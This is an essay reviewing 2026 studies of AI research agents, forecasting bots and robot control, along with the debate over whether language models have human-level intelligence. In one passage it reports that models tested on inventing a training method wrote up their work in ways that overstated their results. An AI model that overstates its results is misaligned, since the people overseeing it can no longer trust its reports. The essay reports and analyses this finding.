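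AI systems have done much worse at research whose answers can't be checked automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a table of data differs from the data a model was trained on. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on its own reasoning, and computers for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

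Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the engineering. The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines without help, although 9 of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first ideas were also similar to those of the original researchers.

The agents failed mostly at deciding what to do next. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. The other tested a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signals could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the work, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the same faults, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

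This contrasts oddly with the unit distance proof. Tsimerman had praised AI systems for being able to "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians, but these agents gave up on their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. Part of the reason may be that they were different models. Another is that a mathematician or a model can often tell exactly where a proof fails, but when a small experiment fails, it is unclear whether the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small.

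Models also have an advantage in mathematics because answers are easy to check. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of answering a hard question well on each attempt. Over 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of producing at least one good answer. If a computer can pick out that answer, the model looks brilliant. But the model is almost useless if the attempts are 300 papers and an expert has to spend days checking each one. Some of the difference between models' results in mathematics and in open-ended research may therefore come from how people select the results, rather than how well the models think.

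Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the reviewers, who had their own favourite approaches, knew that an AI had written the papers. Repeating one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. The agents did find a few things that interested the reviewers, including that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not produce the broad misbehaviour that training on harmful answers can cause.

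### Inventing a method that a computer can check

If the only difficulty were checking, AI systems should do well at inventing training methods, because a computer can measure how much a method helps. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested this. It asked models to invent a method as good as a recently published technique they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

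GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5, the model behind the Jacobian counterexample, achieved 2%. Both had thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments, and their write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully match the human method, even though they had already been exposed to it.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar trial in which agents tried to improve how a small model trains. The agents differed a lot in how well they chose and interpreted experiments, but none produced a fundamentally new method. The best results combined ingredients similar to those in the literature. Bubeck described the unit distance proof in a similar way. Recombining known tools was enough to solve that famous mathematical problem, but in Epoch AI's test it recovered only a small part of what people had achieved.

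Experiments are also much slower than calculations. A model can discard a line of algebra in seconds, but it has to train another model to find out whether a training method works. It can therefore try fewer ideas, and each bad choice wastes more time.

### Is there a growing chasm?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The research trials support the existence of a gap, but they are not fully independent evidence, since all three also worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues. A trial at a single point in time also can't show that the gap is growing.

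According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, the research group METR's original chart showed that the length of task leading models could complete was doubling every four months. In November METR added tasks that need more judgement. It asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

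In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026), Benjamin Todd objects that being worse at something is different from improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and is improving quickly at nearly all of them, including philosophical reasoning. He also argues that being checkable is a matter of degree. Developers can still train a model on tasks that take longer to grade, but training is slower.

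The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues found many of the faults that the human experts found, so developers might be able to use such reviewers as graders in reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would also have judged them correctly. Developers would first have to show that the AI reviewers can recognize a good paper.

AI companies report more success than these trials suggest. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model from a fairly vague instruction. Anthropic similarly said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach. These claims are compatible with the trials, because improving a known procedure doesn't require inventing a new one.

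### Forecasting and steering a robot

Forecasting falls between mathematics and open-ended research. A question about an election or a merger has a definite answer, but nobody can check it until later, and no two questions are quite alike. The forecaster also has to decide which facts matter, and the research agents did badly at a similar task.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares teams of professional forecasters with teams of bots. On questions from May to August 2026, ten professionals outscored the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

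Todd's view fits the forecasting results better, since a large gap in a task that needs judgement closed within about a year. But if there is a growing chasm, forecasting is among the tasks machines can do. Developers can grade forecasts automatically once the events have happened, and they have thousands of old questions for practice. Forecasters also benefit from using existing knowledge carefully, and they rarely need a new concept to estimate the chance that a bill will pass.

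Controlling a body has less in common with the text that language models learn from. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That success rate is too low for a household robot, but high for a system built mainly to work with text and images.

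### Would developers teach skills one at a time?

AI companies spend heavily on exercises that train models in particular skills, such as filling in a spreadsheet or using a web browser. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that training so many skills in advance would be pointless if models were about to learn as a new employee does, picking up what they need on the job rather than rehearsing every program they might use. He thinks human-level AI is not close if models aren't about to learn this way.

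Patel gives the example of a biologist whose work includes looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a certain type of cell. An AI researcher replied that recognizing images is a standard task for neural networks. Patel's point was that a laboratory doesn't want to build a new training program for each small task like this, and doesn't have to when it hires a person. He argues similarly that people can learn to operate a robot by remote control with very little practice, so a machine that learned as people do could already do useful work with today's robots.

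*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes how a blogger asked Claude, a couple of days after the Jacobian result, whether mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude answered that the conjecture was still open and that nobody had found a counterexample. A mathematician who had helped to disprove it would remember doing so, but Claude's weights had not changed, so it had learned nothing from the discovery.

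Patel's argument proves less than it may seem to, because there is another reason to train skills in advance. A company can train a model once to use spreadsheets and then run a million copies, while each person has to learn separately. Advance training would therefore make sense even if the model could learn spreadsheets on the job. Patel accepts this for common tools, but thinks most jobs also depend on a great deal of knowledge specific to one company or situation, which nobody can train into a model beforehand.

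The main reply is that practising enough separate skills may produce a general ability to learn. Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI, argued in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) that reinforcement learning would develop as pretraining did. Developers once trained a separate language model for each task, until they found that one model trained on a vast range of text could pick up new tasks from a few examples. Mechanize expects the same to happen when developers train models on thousands of varied exercises instead of a few. If so, the spending on separate skills would not show that models can't become general learners, because training on those skills would be how they become general learners.

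Small networks learn general methods once their tasks are varied enough, training on office work has improved a model's programming, and leading models have learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people. These results support the reply. Two others support Patel. The research agents didn't change course after receiving weeks' worth of criticism in six days, and a model that makes a discovery can't remember it later.

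Developers could help settle the argument with records they already have. If separate skills are adding up to a general ability to learn, each new skill should take less practice than the ones before it. If a system needs as many exercises to learn its five-hundredth piece of software as it did to learn its fiftieth, Patel is probably right.

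## What a comparison with human thinking can and cannot show

Patel's argument depends on comparing models with people. A new employee can learn a company's unusual booking software in a week, so a model that needs special training for it seems to lack something. Others make the same kind of comparison and reach the opposite conclusion, because models pass exams that most humans would fail.

### From success to intelligence

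When a stranger explains a tax rule clearly, fixes a laptop and tells a good joke, we can conclude that the stranger is intelligent without scanning their brain. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that we should judge machines in the same way in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. They take general intelligence to be the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do, and conclude that today's language models have it.

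Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Johnson's article for the University of California. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. The second tier is expert work, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues think models have reached the first two tiers, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 support at least a case for the third. They add that critics often ask more of machines than of people, since everyone makes mistakes and no one knows everything.

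In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (a longer version of a reply published in *Nature*), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that success on benchmarks doesn't entail generality, because similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, and could do so even with photographs they had never seen. A person who can do this can usually also count the people or guess what they are doing, but nobody expects a pigeon to be able to do those things.

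They report a similar difference for language models. Models and people often reached the same verdict when they rated the reliability of news sources, so scoring only the verdicts would not have revealed the difference. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or hold back, while models tended to answer confidently, even if their input said that the evidence was uncertain.

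Other parts of the reply are weaker. It says AI's mathematical results mostly recombine existing techniques, sometimes on problems that had stayed open because they were obscure. The unit distance problem was famous, although the proof may still mostly recombine existing techniques. The reply also treats AI's small economic effects as evidence against general intelligence, but companies can take years to make good use of a capable machine.

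In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a better reason for treating people and machines differently. We know that other people have brains like ours and learned much as we did, so their exam results are better evidence of intelligence than a machine's. He compares this to shopping for fruit. A shopper can usually recognize fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that many people have been making convincing imitations. Maudlin also brings up the giant table of stored answers, which could pass any written test without being intelligent.

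The table is a good objection to any definition based only on answers, but a real model can't be such a table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^40 possible strings of ten words. Even if only one in a trillion trillion were a sensible question, that would leave 10^16 questions. The K2 Team's largest model has fewer than 4 × 10^11 weights, so a model that answers most such questions well has to use the same weights for many of them. Maudlin responds that language models show how an unintelligent system can give good answers without being impossibly large. But this assumes the models are unintelligent, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

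In a letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) goes further. He argues that intelligence is our only explanation for people's behaviour, whereas we can already explain a language model's behaviour by the fact that engineers built it to predict tokens. On this view, showing that a machine is intelligent would require behaviour that its known mechanism can't fully explain.

Explaining a system's behavior by its mechanism doesn't show that the system lacks intelligence. If biologists one day explained every signal in the brain, people would still be intelligent. A standard that excluded anything with a mechanical explanation would rule out every possible machine, because everything a computer does follows from its mechanism. Knowing the training rule also doesn't tell us what a network learned. Raventós and colleagues used one prediction rule throughout, and their small networks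 memorized when there were few tasks and learned a general method when there were many.

Chen and colleagues are right that behaviour is the evidence to use. Even the difference in confidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe is a difference in behaviour. But passing the bar exam supports a weaker conclusion about a machine than about a person, because we know from long experience what else people who pass can usually do. Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, points out that tests for humans also depend on the assumption that the candidate hasn't memorized large parts of the internet. The remedy is to test the machine on the rest of a lawyer's work, including the parts no exam covers.

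### From strange mistakes to a lack of intelligence

Researchers at Apple found that several models did much worse on simple arithmetic problems when irrelevant remarks were added. In one of these problems, which Mitchell cites, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 190. Mitchell considers the systems' uneven performance a sign that any internal model of the world they have is unlike ours.

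People make similar mistakes, though. In Roitblat's sock puzzle, many start calculating with the ratio, which is as irrelevant as the size of the kiwis.

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that a bizarre mistake doesn't by itself show a lack of general intelligence. They compare such mistakes to optical illusions. A creature immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion might find it ridiculous that people fall for it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to successes. A high IQ score doesn't show that a machine can cope with ordinary life, because the link between IQ-test puzzles and other abilities holds, at best, only in humans.

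This is right about single mistakes, but it doesn't excuse a large number of them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves consider an intelligence more general if it succeeds at more kinds of goals in more kinds of surroundings, so failures on enough different tasks do count against a machine. Strange mistakes also matter in practice because nobody has a complete list of the ones a model will make, whereas people know about optical illusions and use rulers to avoid being misled.

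Psychologists interpret mistakes by distinguishing competence, what a creature knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their favourite toys. In experiments, babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They apparently know that objects fall, and drop their toys because they can't control their hands well.

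One of Firestone's machine examples is an image classifier that labels a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". The classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "bars and swirls", which helps explain this seemingly absurd answer. When researchers showed people such patterns and made them choose from a few of the same labels, they chose the classifier's label more often than by chance. The standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 similarly limited GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score nearly tripled when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves.

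Good performance can also hide poor competence. Mitchell describes a network that was very accurate at telling harmless skin lesions from malignant ones, partly because photographs of malignant lesions often included a ruler.

Someone could blame any failure on performance limits rather than a lack of ability, so that explanation needs to be tested by removing the supposed obstacle and seeing whether the failure goes away. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but this might be because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which is why Firestone thinks chimpanzees really do lack the underlying ability.

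Critics of machines can also exaggerate what people can do, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". ARC Prize, for example, announced that humans score 100% on games that its testers failed to finish more than half the time.

### From the amount of training to the kind of learner

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*Ilya Sutskever*). He was puzzled that models could do so well on hard tests and then make foolish mistakes in practical work. For example, a model might introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

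He explains this by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate more. He also suspects developers choose training exercises that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on.

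The example is persuasive, but it compares two people with different talents. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever replied that such students simply have "it". The example shows that quick learning is a good sign in a student, but not that the other 9,900 hours of practice would harm the talented student, or that people carry skills from programming contests to other work. Experiments on human training have found very little transfer of that kind.

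Chen and colleagues argue that slow learning doesn't count against a machine's intelligence, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. The two are equally good at chess, but flexibility depends on how they handle a new game. If both took up Go, most people would expect the faster learner to do better at first.

The number of games or words that a system needed in the past is only indirect evidence of how quickly it can learn something new. GPT-6 Astra had an enormous amount of training, and then learned most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the median tester. Before treating the amount of training as evidence of a different kind of intelligence, one would have to compare how quickly people and the system improve when they start with comparable experience.

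### How many words a child hears

Children hear at most 30 to 40 million words by age three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the total at about 50 million by age five, when children process grammar much as adults do. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses 100 million by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives about 350 million by college age. Either teenagers take in words much faster than children do, perhaps by reading, or these estimates are rather rough.

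The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, or about 11.6 trillion words at 1.3 tokens per word. That is more than 100,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. But the model also learned much chemistry, law and computer code that no 13-year-old knows, so we can't use this ratio to work out how much text a model needs to learn what a child knows.

Researchers have tested this by training models on much less text. In the main categories of the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition, entrants train models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. A common test measures how often a model gives the correct sentence in a pair, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score about 90%. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model they reviewed scored 81% after training on 10 million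 words and 86% after 100 million.

By comparison, a model in *Reading Without a Reader* scored 80.5% on the same kind of test after about 230 billion words. So a better training method can replace a lot of text, at least for basic grammar. The comparison isn't exact, because the best BabyLM model learned partly by filling gaps from the words on both sides, while the other model only predicted the next token. A child listening to a sentence can't use the words that come later. Many BabyLM models also go through the same text up to ten times.

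These models do much worse on some rarer constructions. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a child has to move the second "is" to the front, because the first belongs to the description of the boy. Moving the first would give "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Models trained on up to 50 million words did hardly better than chance at forming questions, and more data within that range didn't help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that research on language models has not shown whether grammar can be learned from a child's experience without an inborn bias towards certain rules.

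Other knowledge may require more than text. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of what children in 20 families heard at home. Models trained on one family's speech scored about 55% to 58% on average in a test of simple grammar. Training on all 20 families' speech, about 2.8 million tokens, raised the best score to 67%. On a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, every model stayed at about 50%, which is chance. However, the models received only the words, while the children could also see what their parents were talking about. Even the combined transcripts contain less than a tenth of the speech that a child who is often spoken to may hear by the age of three.

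### Whether learning speeds up

Frank tested whether children get faster at learning words as they gain experience, using records of which words 1,841 children could say at different ages. In Frank's model, the odds that a child can say a particular word grow in proportion to

age^κ

If κ (kappa) is 1, each month of experience adds the same amount of evidence about the word. If κ is larger, later months add more. Estimates of κ for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

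Suppose there is a 10% chance that a child can say "spoon" at 20 months. By 24 months, that chance would rise to only 12% with a κ of 1, but to 43% with a κ of 10.6, which makes the odds about seven times as high. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child can hear "ibex" a few times and repeat it the next day.

Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and measured κ against the amount of training. κ stayed around 1, so the models didn't get faster at learning words. This experiment supports Sutskever's claim better than the comparison of the two students does, because it measures how learning changes with experience.

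The comparison still doesn't explain why children start to learn words faster. They may be using the words and grammar they know to work out new words, which would be learning how to learn. But their brains and mouths are also maturing, and Harlow's youngest monkeys hardly improved at learning, however many problems they practised. The models were also far too small to represent current systems. Frank accepts that language models can develop in-context learning, but says that they typically need vastly more data than children receive.

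### Whether evolution did the pretraining

Evolution was one possible answer to Patel's question about the human equivalent of pretraining. On this view, a child's 50 million words are only the last stage of a training process that took billions of years, so comparing the child with a network that starts from random weights is unfair.

Sutskever suggested testing this idea by comparing skills our ancestors long needed with skills that are new. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may have given us a lot of help with both. That could explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever thinks that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his time at home. But people didn't need algebra or programming until very recently. If they also learn these quickly and reliably, he argues,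 they probably have a better way of learning in general.

This is a good argument against the idea that evolution gave us knowledge of each subject in advance. It is weaker against the idea that evolution gave us the better way of learning, which would also be a kind of pretraining. Algebra may also draw on much older abilities, such as keeping track of objects. Sutskever counts language as recent, along with mathematics and programming, but the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children can learn grammar only because they are born with constraints on which rules to consider.

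Evolution can therefore explain why children have a head start, but the difference remains. A company with only 50 records of a rare type of engine failure needs a system that can learn from them, regardless of whether people are better at this because of evolution, their upbringing or, as Sutskever also considers possible, neurons that do more computing than we think.

### From a different mechanism or body to a limit on ability

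Firestone gave one example of a machine failure that seemed deep. Nine image-recognition networks could learn to tell whether one shape was inside another, but did hardly better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Signals in these networks travel in only one direction, whereas the brain also sends signals back to earlier stages. The researchers who ran the tests concluded that such one-way networks were fundamentally bad at learning visual relations.

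Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks after all. The failure of nine networks without feedback was good evidence about those networks, but it couldn't show that all such networks would fail. Similarly, if people solve a problem with a particular mechanism, we know that mechanism can work, but another might work too.

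Many people think human-like intelligence requires a body. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained only on language would never come close to human intelligence, however long it was trained. Mitchell argues that people learn by acting on the world and caring about the results, while a language model has no body and no desires of its own.

Chen and colleagues reply that we would consider an alien intelligent even if it only ever spoke to us by radio. They also give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and a synthesized voice. Will Conner objects in the comments at Daily Nous that Hawking had a body and acted in the world with the help of technology. Hawking also had an ordinary childhood and learned of his illness only at 21. His case shows that someone can keep a brilliant mind after losing most movement,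 but not that such a mind could develop without a body.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, then dismiss physical tasks as a human-centred requirement. The alien on the radio may not qualify if the definition includes catching a ball, but may qualify easily if it includes only what someone could do through a keyboard, even though the alien's mind is the same in both cases.

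Conner's more serious worry is that a general intelligence has to learn from the results of its actions, but that doesn't require a human body. A model that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again is getting feedback, and developers now train models this way. Even if LeCun and Browning are right about models trained on language alone, they could be wrong about these systems.

The ability to set goals is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which could count as intelligent even though it answered only when asked. But deciding what to ask is a large part of some jobs. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested received their questions from people and still did badly at choosing what to investigate next.

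Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, call it a category error to compare a machine with an individual. They point out that no scientist works alone and that groups can do better than even their most capable members. They argue that human intelligence is social and depends on a shared language and culture, while AI systems work in isolation and learn from a narrow slice of humanity, since about 80% of online content is in ten languages.

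Rodriguez Louro and Rodger are right that a physicist with a library and colleagues can do much more than a physicist alone on an island. But this is a reason to compare groups with groups, and AI systems don't have to work in isolation. In some of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a model divided a long job among copies of itself. Language models also learn from what millions of people have written, so they draw on part of the culture that makes individuals clever. If the two kinds of intelligence really couldn't be compared, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger would have no basis for their conclusion that AI is the narrower one.

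### Which questions need people

A hospital that wants to know whether a model can safely summarize patients' notes should have it summarize some and count the serious mistakes. The hospital doesn't need to know whether the model understands the notes as a doctor does. It needs to compare the model's results with doctors' results only if it has to decide which of them should write the summaries.

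Most of the dispute about narrow training can be investigated without a comparison with human thinking. To find out whether practice on a fixed set of tasks produces skill at new ones, researchers have to control the practice and then test performance on new tasks. The experiments with shop prices and number grids did this without testing any people.

A claim that a machine learns as quickly as people, or in a human-like way, requires a comparison. The machine and the people need the same task and equally clear instructions, and researchers have to consider what each already knew. They also have to specify which ability they are comparing. As the blog post *Turing cycles* points out, "human-level intelligence" refers to a mix of related abilities, so a machine may have reached it in one sense and not in another.

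Human learning also shows what is possible. Children learn to talk from about 50 million words, so there must be some way to learn a language from that much experience, even if it takes a child's brain, eyes and family. Sutskever applies the same reasoning to learning in general, and thinks a machine could do it because people can.
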